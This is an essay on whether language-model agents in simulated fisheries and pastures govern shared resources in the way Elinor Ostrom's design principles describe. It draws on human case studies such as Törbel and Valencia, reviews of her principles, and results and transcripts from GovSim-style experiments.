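# Self-governance among language-model agents and Ostrom's design principles for the commons

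## The eight principles and what would count as self-governance

A common-pool resource, or commons, is hard to keep people out of and shrinks as each user takes from it. Examples include fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater basins. Users who each look after only their own interests can destroy the stock they all depend on. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) studied communities that had avoided this, some of them for centuries, under rules they had made themselves, and she shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for the work. Since 2024 computer scientists have run related experiments in which they put several AI language models in charge of a simulated fishery or pasture and record whether the stock survives. The models can only talk in some versions, while in others they can fine one another, elect a leader or write laws. Whether this counts as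 self-governance in Ostrom's sense depends on what she found and on how much of the institution the experimenter built beforehand.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's answer

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) distinguishes a resource system from the units people take out of it. In a fishery, for example, the fishing ground is a stock and the tons of fish landed are a flow. The stock lasts as long as average withdrawal does not exceed average replenishment. The distinction also separates a commons from a public good, such as a weather forecast. It is hard to keep people from using either, but one person's use of a forecast leaves just as much for everyone else, while a fish that one person lands is no longer available to others.

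In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers of *Science* to picture a pasture "open to all". A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herders share. So each herder keeps adding cows. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," Hardin wrote. He later allowed two ways out, private enterprise or socialism, and expected that someone would have to force either one on the herders.

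Ostrom presents the argument as a prisoner's dilemma game between two herders. If both limit their herds to half of what the meadow can carry, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, that one loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. A herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the neighbour does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing.

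Ostrom disputed the assumption that the herders in the game cannot make binding agreements or change the rules. Hardin's pasture has no members and no rules of use. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls this open access and says the mistake was to treat it as shared ownership in general. Real users of a commons often know each other and can talk. Field studies found many who had worked out lasting rules. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published form of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom reports that talk alone reduces overharvesting in laboratory games.

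In her chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom writes that some users, though not all, will spend time and energy making rules, obey burdensome rules while they believe most others do, monitor each other, and punish offenders even at a loss to themselves. Conventional theory predicts none of this. A rule that saves a fishery benefits every fisher, including those who did not help make it, so each has a reason to leave the rule-making to others. Ostrom calls this a second-level dilemma. Enforcing the rule is a third, for the same reason. If people cannot solve the first dilemma, it is puzzling that they would solve two more to escape it.

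### The eight principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that long-lived commons shared, but found none. Swiss villages, Japanese villages and Spanish irrigators all had different rules. She then looked for more general similarities in the kinds of rules and procedures they used, and arrived at eight "design principles". She did not assume that the fishers and farmers had these principles in mind.

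Several of the examples below come from Alanya, on the Turkish coast. By the early 1970s its hundred or so fishers were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best fishing sites. They settled on a system in which each fisher draws a starting site by lot and then moves one site along every day.

1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends. Every September Alanya's fishers draw up a list of who is eligible and a list of all the named fishing sites.
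2. Fit between rules and local conditions: the limits on taking suit the place, and they match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money. Irrigators at Alicante in Spain, who have had a large storage dam since 1594, buy hours of water at a Sunday auction. Those at Valencia, without such storage, draw water in a fixed order.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules bind can take part in changing them. Members of the Alanya cooperative spent more than a decade trying out versions of their system.
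4. Monitoring: whoever checks the resource and its users is a user or answers to the users. Where farmers take turns at a canal, the next in line stands waiting and sees at once if his neighbour runs over time.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. In Japanese mountain villages the guards collected sake from people they caught breaking the rules.
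6. Dispute resolution: users have a quick, cheap and local place to settle quarrels. In Alanya it is the coffeehouse.
7. Recognition by outside authorities: the government does not contest the users' right to make their own rules. Alanya's fishers deposit their signed list of sites with the mayor and the local gendarme each year, and the officials accept it.
8. Nesting: in large systems, small units sit inside bigger ones, each with its own tasks. One set of rules may divide water among the main branches of an irrigation system, and another may divide it among the farmers along a single channel.

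The fifth principle surprised Ostrom. She had spent fifteen years studying police departments and knew the economics of crime, in which a penalty has to outweigh the expected gain from the offence. In many of her cases, the first penalties were far too small for that. She came to see them as a way of informing the offender, who learns that someone was watching and infers that others would be caught too. A fisher who is willing to hold back if the others do needs that assurance.

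She also thought that the first five principles support one another. Users who wrote the rules, know who is bound by them and find the burdens fair have more reason to monitor one another and punish violations, and the monitoring keeps other users willing to comply. So an experiment that only adds a fine tests the fifth principle without the other four that accompanied it in the field.

In 1990 Ostrom called the list speculative and declined to say that any of the eight principles was necessary. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the research centre at Indiana University that bears her name, adds that failed commons usually lack them. Ostrom meant the principles to explain why institutions, once people have them, last across generations. She treated why people organise in the first place as a separate question, with its own list of causes, such as the size of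 the group and how much its members depend on the resource. A run of twelve simulated months may therefore show whether agents set up monitoring, or whether monitoring helps them, but it can show very little about whether their institutions would last for generations.

### Why a harvest limit is not yet an institution

Ostrom sorts rules into three levels. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as who may fish where and when, who keeps watch, and how cheats are punished. Collective-choice rules govern how the group makes and changes its operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who takes part in those decisions and how the group makes its collective-choice rules. In Alanya, the rule that fishers move to the next site each day is operational. The cooperative's procedure for deciding on the system is a collective-choice rule, and the national legislation that gave such cooperatives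 authority over "local arrangements" is close to a constitutional rule.

Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which helps fishers plan around them. When something goes wrong, people who govern themselves move back and forth between the levels, while people without that power can only choose the best strategy within rules set by someone else.

A harvest limit belongs to the operational level and is barely a rule on its own. For Ostrom, an institution consists of working rules, which people actually use, monitor and enforce. She would not call something a "rule" unless most of those affected know of it and expect others to monitor and punish breaches. Suppose five fishers on a lake each take ten tons a month. They may have an agreement they would enforce, or each may have independently divided the sustainable catch by five. The catch figures would be the same in both cases until someone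 took thirty tons, or until the stock fell and ten became too much.

### A fishery run by language models

A language model is a program trained to continue text. By itself, it keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. A language-model agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop. The program prompts the model with the rules of the world, the current situation and some stored memories. It then turns the model's reply into an action, updates the world, saves a note of what happened, and prompts the model again.

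Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which many later studies use, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The agents all run on the same model and get the same instructions, which state the rules, a price of $1,000 a ton, and the goal of optimising income over the long run.

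Each month, each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program distributes the available fish at random, one unit at a time. It then announces who caught what, in the voice of a mayor, and opens a group chat. After the chat, it asks each agent for anything worth remembering. The remaining fish then double, up to the cap of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently; otherwise the run ends after twelve months. The design has changed little since. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) alternates harvest and talk in the same way, with groups of three as well as five.

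If the month starts with a stock *S* and the agents together catch *H*, next month's stock is the smaller of 100 and 2(*S* − *H*). The sustainable harvest, which is the largest catch after which the stock grows back to its former level, is therefore half the stock in the lake.

The group can therefore take 50 tons from a full lake every month, or ten tons per agent, indefinitely, because the remaining 50 double to 100. If one agent takes 30 tons while the other four keep to ten, the total catch is 70, and the remaining 30 grow back only to 60. The group can restore the lake the next month by taking no more than 2 tons each, which leaves 50 to double to 100. Over the two months, the agent that overfished lands 32 tons and the others land 12 each, whereas each agent would have landed 20 if all five had kept to ten a month. As with Hardin's herder, one user gets the whole gain from the extra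 catch, while all five share the later loss.

If the group keeps catching ten tons each after the bad month, it takes 50 of the 60 tons, the remaining 10 double to 20, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. The same limit was exactly right when the lake held 100 tons. To survive a bad month, the agents have to notice the shortfall and agree on a lower limit, and probably also deal with whoever caused it.

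GovSim provides part of this governance for its agents. The experimenters decide who belongs to the group. The mayor's catch report is always accurate, takes no effort or money from the agents, and arrives whether or not they ask for it, though the experimenters can switch it off. Ostrom's irrigators had to monitor each other or pay guards to do it. Agents that respond sensibly to a catch report show that they can use monitoring, but not that they can arrange it.

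### Imposed, offered, authored, unprompted

Simulated institutions therefore need to be graded by how much of them the agents made. In an imposed institution, the experimenter fixes everything, as with the mayor's report. In an offered institution, the experimenter builds something that the agents may use or ignore. For example, agents might have the option to give up one ton of their own catch to take three tons away from another agent, a form of what economists call costly punishment. In an authored institution, the agents write the content through a procedure they were given. In an unprompted institution, they create it without being given a procedure.

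*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a clear case of agents authoring their own rules. In this variant of the GovSim fishery, the agents debate after each harvest and may propose a law, written as a short computer program. A checker tests the law on a copy of the simulated world and returns any errors, which the agents have up to two chances to fix. If a majority then votes for the law, it takes effect and runs every round. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move money between accounts or remove a member from the group. In one version the group also has a treasury of 100 units, which leave it only under a law the agents have passed.

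Rehm remarks that in earlier studies the experimenter chose the institution or set its bounds. This is also true of Rehm's own study, to a lesser extent. In Ostrom's terms, the agents write the operational rules, but under a collective-choice rule imposed on them. Rehm supplied the majority vote, the checker and the list of things a law may cover. A single label for a whole study can hide this, so it helps to ask at which level the agents were free to set the rules.

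Institutions that agents create unprompted are harder to find and recognise. One would exist if an agent proposed in the group chat a warning for a first offence and a reduced catch for a second, the others agreed, and they later carried out the penalties. Piatti and colleagues print a sample prompt in which John's memory mentions Jack's proposal for a collective lake conservation fund and the need to think about contributions and management. The rules of the game don't mention a fund, but the agents could only talk and name a tonnage, so they had no way to pay into one. When agents in such a limited environment create no lasting institutions, the reason may be that they lack the means.

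The grading matters most for fines. In the two-herder game, imagine that an outside authority fines anyone who overgrazes 2 units. If the other herder shows restraint, overgrazing now earns 9 and restraint earns 10. If the other herder overgrazes, overgrazing earns −2 and restraint earns −1. Restraint earns more in both cases, so any player who compares the payoffs will choose it. Ostrom used this game to show how much the authority has to know. If it fines overgrazers with probability *p* and mistakenly fines restrained herders with probability *q*, restraint earns more only when *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half. An authority that judges each herder correctly seven times in ten (*p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.3) leaves them in the original dilemma, because the difference is only 0.4.

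An experiment that imposes such a fine on language-model agents can show that they respond to a penalty, but even perfect obedience wouldn't show that they would have proposed the fine or voted for it. The experimenter was responsible for devising the fine, winning agreement to it, catching offenders and providing the resources for all this. Those tasks are Ostrom's second- and third-level dilemmas, which conventional theory predicted people would fail to solve.

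Offered punishment is somewhat stronger evidence of self-governance, since an agent that uses it gives something up to enforce a norm, though the idea of punishing came from outside. Authored laws are stronger evidence still, at least about the content of the rules, although a prompt that asks for proposals is also a strong hint that the situation calls for a law. Only the unprompted case is direct evidence of whether agents can invent governance themselves. But it would be unfair to judge agents by that standard alone, because one of Ostrom's own examples of self-governance is closer to the authored case than to the unprompted one: Alanya's fishers had a cooperative to meet in, backed by a national statute.

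## What human communities and laboratory groups did

When Ostrom described her long-lasting cases in 1990, the youngest institution was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Anthropologists and historians have recorded who made the rules, who kept watch and what offenders paid in two of them, the Alpine pastures of Törbel and the irrigation canals around Valencia.

### Cows and hay at Törbel

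Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom relies on studies of it that the anthropologist Robert Netting published in the 1970s and early 1980s. Families there own their grainfields, gardens and hay meadows privately, and hold the summer pastures, the forests and the stony "waste" land in common. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought a field gained no right to the pasture unless the existing members admitted him.

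Since 1517, a citizen has been allowed to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he can feed over the winter. Winter hay grows on private land, so a family's own meadows limit its use of the common ones, and nobody has to work out each year how much grass the mountain can spare. Compliance is also easy to check. A few herdsmen tend all the village's cows together and make cheese from the milk, and each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent. Someone therefore has to count the cows as soon as they arrive, and a farmer who hid one would lose the cheese he was due for it.

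In the village of Törbel, all citizens vote on the statutes. The cattle owners meet once a year to discuss the rules and elect officials, who hire the herdsmen, fine people for misuse and organise repairs to paths and corrals. Owners usually contribute labour or fees in proportion to their cattle. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the quota and keeps half the money, so he gains personally from doing a job that benefits everyone. Ostrom describes these fines as substantial, so her account lends little support to the idea that penalties start small.

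Farmers in Switzerland rarely overgraze pastures of this kind. Where they have, either the limits were too loose or several villages shared one pasture without any rules above the village level. Besides the rules, late marriage, celibacy and emigration helped protect Törbel's land until the nineteenth century by limiting the number of people who depended on it. However, as labour has become more expensive, Swiss villages that require unanimity to change their institutions have adapted more slowly than those that do not.

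### Water and fines around Valencia

Eight main canals carry the water of the river Turia to 16,000 hectares of farmland near Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast. More than four-fifths of the farms cover less than one hectare. On 29 May 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met at a monastery to approve written rules. These settled who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay.

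The farmers on seven of the canals elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must himself farm land that the canal waters. He usually appoints a small staff of guards, or ditch-riders. The farmers pay the ditch-riders and can watch them while waiting for water, and a syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose his post. Disputes go to a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, which meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics act as judges, except for the one whose canal is involved. They hear the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide at once.

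In an ordinary dry season, the water passed from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer took as much as his crops needed, provided he wasted none, and if he was not ready when it arrived, he waited for the next round. In years when water was plentiful, farmers could take what they needed whenever there was water in the canal. In a severe drought, the crops most in need of water came first, and the syndic increasingly decided how long each farmer could irrigate. The farmers had a procedure for switching rules when the supply changed. Agents that agree to catch ten tons of fish each, and still catch ten tons after the stock has fallen, have no such procedure.

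The best record of what offenders paid comes from Castellón, a neighbouring district with a similar system, where the books of fines survive for two years. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% were for taking water illegally, and the others were for damage such as flooding a road. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once that year.

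The authorised fines were high, but officials charged a few pennies at most, depending on the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Stealing water in a drought could save a whole crop, so such small fines would hardly have deterred anyone by themselves. Ostrom thought they helped keep farmers willing to cooperate. A small fine caused some humiliation to a farmer who normally obeyed and had broken the rules once in desperation, whereas a harsh one would have caused lasting resentment.

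Ostrom also estimated how often farmers obeyed the rules. If each of Castellón's roughly 1,000 households had a turn every two weeks, they had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 such offences, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be just over 3%.

*Not only peasants* (2017), a study of Valencia's canals in medieval and early modern times, concludes that the canal communities were not examples of institutional continuity or autonomous self-regulation. The 1435 meeting was routine, and only the survival of its minutes was exceptional. The communities included lords and knights as well as peasants, and in 1493 one community appointed three deputies, all knights and lords of villages along the canal. A law of King James I, who conquered Valencia in the thirteenth century, had made town governments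 responsible for ensuring that the canal officials did their work.

Ostrom had allowed for part of this objection. Her definition of long survival let the daily rules change, as long as users changed them through their own procedures. But the objection is also about whether those procedures were the users' own. Castellón's books are still good evidence that frequent monitoring and small fines went together with little theft, but weaker evidence that ordinary farmers designed the system.

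### Ninety-one later studies

Two cases cannot establish a general principle, and Ostrom drew up her list from the cases she knew. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the list against 91 studies published after her book. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles were present. They left an entry blank when a study did not mention a principle or was unclear about it, so each principle has between 22 and 63 usable cases.

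They split three of the principles in two. They separated the boundaries around the group of users from the boundaries around the resource. They divided the principle of fit into one condition that the rules suit the place and another that users' benefits match their contributions. For monitoring, they asked whether anyone keeps watch and whether the monitors are users or answer to them.

| Condition | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it |
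|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
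| Cheap local dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities did better with each of these conditions than without it, although for nesting the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Success was most strongly associated with having monitors who answer to the users. For example, two forests in Nepal both had hired guards. In one, the users paid and supervised the guards, while in the other the local authorities paid them and the users had no part in supervision. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much from the second forest.

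Cox and colleagues later proposed dividing monitoring differently, into watching the users and watching the resource, because each had often mattered on its own. GovSim's program does both for its agents, so they have no monitor to supervise.

The table shows associations, and cause may run the other way. In a statistical study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found guards more often where the forest was in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards and imposing more fines when a forest is in trouble. Similarly, a group in a simulation may punish often because its stock is already collapsing.

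Counting one principle at a time also does not show how the principles work together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases. They defined success more strictly, requiring both a resource in good condition and a community free of serious conflict and distrust. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of eleven conditions close to those in the table, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six conditions, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded.

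Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a row of yes-or-no answers and looks for the smallest sets of answers that go with success. Only 27 of the 69 cases had the complete rows this method needs, so they ran it twice more on all 69, once counting every gap as a no and once as a yes, to see which results still held. Rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, were important for every kind of resource. A clearly defined group of users mattered more for resources that move around, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as a forest or the water in a canal.

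Most simulations of language-model agents use a fishery, but there is little evidence on sanctions in human fisheries. Of the 20 fisheries Baggio and colleagues studied, four had graduated sanctions, four did not, and they could not tell for the other 12.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In a laboratory, an experimenter can add one institution at a time, as Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) did with a simulated common-pool resource in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title alludes to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. The players repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a common pool whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. As on Hardin's pasture, each player could gain by investing more in the pool than was best for the group.

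Groups that could not communicate overused the pool and wasted most of what it could have earned them. Groups that could talk did much better, even though their promises were not binding. In another version, players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine someone else. They did so readily and overuse fell, but the fees and fines cancelled out the benefit. Groups that talked first and then chose to adopt fines did best, earning close to the maximum and seldom punishing anyone.

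Costly punishment did little good when group members couldn't talk, but was associated with near-perfect management when the group had discussed and chosen it. Groups that can agree to adopt fines may be better at cooperating anyway, so the fines may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any simulation that lets agents fine each other but not talk, and then reports that punishment fails.

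In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under punishment if they could avoid it. They studied 84 players in seven populations of twelve. In their public-good game, players decided how much to contribute to a common fund instead of how much to take from a stock. Players could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group without sanctions, and could switch during the game. Many avoided the sanctioning group at first. But according to the study's abstract, quoted in Giberson's *Punish or Perish?* (2006), "the entire population migrates successively to the sanctioning institution" and cooperates strongly there.

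The players in that experiment already had a working alternative, and they could switch groups without persuading anyone. Fishers who share a lake usually have neither advantage. The result therefore shows people adopting an existing sanctioning system, which is easier than building one. Members could also reward each other, so punishment alone may not explain why players switched.

Neither experiment tested whether it helps to start with small penalties. In the field, people may obey because they made the rules themselves and regard them as legitimate, not because the fines are graduated. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) separates these explanations with an experiment on people sharing a resource. It compares graduated sanctions with strict ones, and sanctions imposed by the experimenters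 with those chosen by the players. A test of whether graduated penalties help agents needs both comparisons, because a group that votes for graduated fines and then prospers may have benefited from the vote rather than from the graduation.

### Disputes over what the principles are worth

Ostrom chose her long-lasting cases because they had lasted, so the features they share might be just as common among communities that ruined their resource. To address this, she also examined how far the principles were present in failures, including cases with violent conflict and deteriorating resources. Cox and colleagues' sample also contains many failures, which make up 30 of the 63 cases for which they could code whether the group of users was clearly defined. Including failures partly answers the objection, but communities that broke up before any researcher arrived are probably missing from all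 these studies.

The origins of the successful institutions are missing as well. Ostrom wrote that she did not know what conditions had been like before users began to try out rules "in the mists of time". Simulations have an advantage here because the program records every run from the first month, including the runs that collapse and any proposals that nobody took up.

A second difficulty is that written rules can differ from what people do. Someone who read only Castellón's statutes would have thought its fines were harsh. Ghate and Nagendra compared three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Ostrom responded to this difficulty by studying working rules instead of written ones. A law passed by a group of agents likewise counts for little until someone applies it to an offence.

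Frances Cleaver studied water management in Nkayi, a district of Zimbabwe, where people would rather take time to reach consensus than impose penalties. Cooperation there rested on family ties, shared labour, churches and savings clubs. If cooperation depends on relationships like these, a list of formal features such as Ostrom's can miss what sustains it. Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles are incomplete. They named group size, differences among users and the wider political regime as other influences, and also discussed access to markets. They did not think this weakened the statistical support for the principles.

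Other critics feared that governments and aid agencies would treat the list as a recipe. A rule imposed from outside can easily violate the principle that rules should suit local conditions. In Dhulikhel, Nepal, the municipality banned people from taking anything from a forest where they had traditionally gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs. Few obeyed, and pressure on the forest grew. Ostrom warned against panaceas, and she strongly doubted that even her successful communities had found the best possible rules.

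Ostrom's successors disagree somewhat about how far the principles determine success. Cox and colleagues read them as probabilistic, meaning that they improve a community's chances but guarantee nothing. Baggio and colleagues suggest that clusters of principles may be necessary for success, and that the cluster depends on the resource and the technology. Necessity is the stronger claim, and it is hard to establish from 27 complete cases. On either reading, it would be a mistake to give agents all eight principles and treat the outcome as proof that Ostrom was right or wrong, or to mark agents down for managing a small lake without nested organisations.

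### The pattern to look for in agents

Agents that governed a commons as these people did would talk and agree on a limit, normally before introducing fines, and would lower the limit when the stock fell. Some would give up income to monitor or punish others. Penalties would be small for a first offence and larger for repeated ones, and most offenders would not reoffend. If punishment were optional, the agents might well avoid it at first and adopt it after seeing how they fared without it.

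Much of this can be observed only when somebody breaks a rule, which may not happen often enough in a short simulation. Five agents who each choose a catch twelve times make 60 decisions in a run. At the rate of theft recorded in Castellón, they would commit about one offence in every two runs, and the same agent would hardly ever offend twice. A simulation of that length can't show whether penalties rise for repeat offenders unless its agents break rules much more often than those fifteenth-century Spanish farmers did, or the experimenter adds a persistent cheat.

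## Groups that can only talk

When agents share a resource and can talk to each other, but their environment provides no votes, fines or laws, they have to create any institutions themselves. The original version of GovSim is such an environment. Piatti and colleagues used it to test models from 2023 and early 2024, and other researchers have since repeated the experiment with newer models.

### Which groups survived

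GovSim uses the same arithmetic in three settings: the fishery, a pasture where sheep eat grass that grows back, and a river that factories pollute. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting. Only five models kept a resource going for all twelve months in any run.

| Model | Fishery runs survived (of 5) | Pasture runs survived (of 5) | River runs survived (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
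| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, had perfect survival records in the fishery. Each agent could land 120 tons over a year without harming the stock, but GPT-4-turbo agents averaged 109 tons and GPT-4o agents only 71. The GPT-4o groups therefore survived partly by leaving about two-fifths of the sustainable catch in the lake.

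Eight other models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Agents in GovSim harvest before they talk, so these groups collapsed before any discussion. Their failure shows poor foresight, but it doesn't show whether they could have governed themselves.

Many of these models seem not to have known how much they could sustainably take. In one variant, the experimenters added a line to each agent's memory that gave the correct limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. Average survival rose by four months, and the fishery survived in all five of Claude 3 Haiku's runs, up from none. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" However, Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that the improvement came mainly from the number rather than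 the moral principle.

Silverio and colleagues also found that a model with 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource, although Piatti and colleagues had seen only the largest models succeed. This fits an earlier finding by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery and added DeepSeek-V3, which survived every run with an almost perfect average catch of 119 tons per agent.

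Newer models can also manage without talking. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw money from a pool that doubled each round, up to a cap. In the equal-power version, where the agents could neither talk nor punish, five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and o3, survived all five runs.

The payoffs in Borah's game made restraint easier than in GovSim. The agents shared the value of whatever remained, so each $3 an agent took earned it one point but lost it three-quarters of a point. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing that month. GPT-4o-mini survived every run of Borah's game but emptied the lake at once when Curvo and colleagues put it in the fishery. A survival rate therefore depends on the game as much as on the model, and agents can achieve a high one without an institution or even talking to each other.

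### What talking changed

Piatti and colleagues also ran four of the better models they tested without the group chat. Decisions to take more than the sustainable amount became about 22 percentage points more common, but average survival fell by only one month, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4o groups in the fishery lasted all twelve months whether or not they could talk, but the share of excessive catches was under 1% with talk and 32% without it. On the river, the same model's groups lasted about nine months with talk and two without. Qwen-110B fishery groups lasted longer without talk, though there were few runs and the results varied widely. Talk reduced overuse, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory games, but whether it saved the resource depended on the model and the setting.

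Curvo and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini agents on the same lake, which showed more directly how one agent's words can change another's catch. The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, then cut back after hearing the others propose a lower catch. When four of the five agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, every run survived. When three did, only a third of runs survived, because the first month's damage was greater. Groups with a GPT-4o-mini majority collapsed almost immediately.

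The DeepSeek-V3 agents caught less than usual when the stock was in danger, but the catch figures cannot show whether they had agreed on a procedure for shortages, as Valencia's irrigators had.

### What the agents said

The published transcripts contain several agreements on limits. In one GPT-4 fishery, four agents have caught ten tons each and the fifth has caught nine. One agent, John, remarks that they all seem to have had a similar strategy, which suggests that they had not agreed on it. He warns that their 49-ton total is close to the limit and suggests a collective cap. Another agent, Kate, proposes 40 tons.

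Agents' saved notes can preserve an agreement after the conversation ends. In one of GovSim's sample prompts, the memories of an agent named John include the community's decision to limit everyone to ten tons.

The transcripts also contain rebukes. In one experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four agents fish together for three months and then added a newcomer, Luke. His prompt told him to make money, not to care whether the fish ran out, and to be willing to break the rules. In one conversation, the group has just taken 80 tons, half of it Luke's. John names Luke, says he is concerned, and asks him to consider changing his strategy. Luke admits he has been aggressive and suggests a meeting to draw up a sustainable fishing plan.

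In the successful run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer, Luke, reduced his catch after talking with the others, although nobody fined him or threatened to. With a newcomer, the resource survived in all five fishery runs but in none of the pasture or river runs. The established agents may have been mild partly because their own prompt told them that they cared about the village and its people.

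Curvo and colleagues print a similar exchange from a mixed group. Luke, running on GPT-4o-mini, had caught 20 tons, more than the others. John, running on DeepSeek-V3, points this out and proposes 10 tons each. Luke agrees "if everyone else does the same". In Ostrom's account, monitoring and small penalties help people keep conditional promises like this one.

A more elaborate rule appeared when Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish. Agents sharing a house had to remove the rubbish, at some sacrifice to themselves, before the house became unlivable. They discussed taking turns, and sometimes did so. A rota is an operational rule, like the one that moves Alanya's fishers from site to site. The experimenters had not suggested it, though they think the models may have learned the custom of rotating chores from their training data. Agents in the fishery version did not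 discuss taking turns.

None of these fishery conversations includes a threat, a scale of penalties, a proposal for someone to keep watch, or a request that others report their catches. Piatti and colleagues looked for punishment more systematically by having GPT-4-turbo assign every utterance to one of eight categories. More than half of the talk was negotiation, while excuses and punishment together made up about 1%.

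That 1% is hard to interpret. One of the researchers checked 100 utterances and agreed with the model's label on 72, so the error rate is far larger than 1%. The definition of punishment was also narrow, covering only *imposing* consequences. If an agent proposed that anyone who exceeded ten tons should skip a month, the model could reasonably have labeled this "solution proposing". The low count of punishment therefore doesn't rule out attempts to design a penalty.

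### What the program supplied

In GovSim, the mayor announces every catch, so monitoring is imposed and rebuking Luke required no investigation. Later versions keep the information public. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses the fishery to compare models trained on different descriptions of AI users, lets agents see the public outcomes. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the conversation and the universalization hint, but its agents still see what each other agent took in earlier rounds.

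A run with the mayor's reports switched off would be a much better test of Ostrom's fourth principle, monitoring. To monitor each other, agents would have to ask for reports, compare the claimed total with the change in the stock, and work out who was lying. In the fishery this comparison would sometimes fail, because a full lake refills to 100 tons after any total catch from 0 to 50 tons.

GovSim's prompt also encourages negotiation by stating that agents can use the conversation to persuade others to change their behaviour next month. It includes a worked example in which a catch of 30 tons lets the lake refill. The agents still have to choose a limit and agree on it, but the idea of influencing each other's catches comes from the experimenters.

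The agents lack the means to impose sanctions. An agent can punish an overfisher only by scolding it or by taking more fish itself, which hurts everybody. The group could ask the offender to take less next month, but the offender would have to enforce that penalty on itself.

### Three herders and four kinds of collapse

In *MASTOC-LLM*, Tuoti (2026) looks directly for Ostrom's institutions. The simulation adapts an older model of Hardin's pasture in which herders followed a fixed formula. Here, language models control three herders who differ from one another. At each step, a herder's prompt describes the grass, the size of the herder's own herd and what the others are doing. The experimenter can also include messages from neighbours and a memory of recent rounds. The herder then adds a cow, removes one or leaves its herd unchanged. It gives a reason for its choice and may send a short message.

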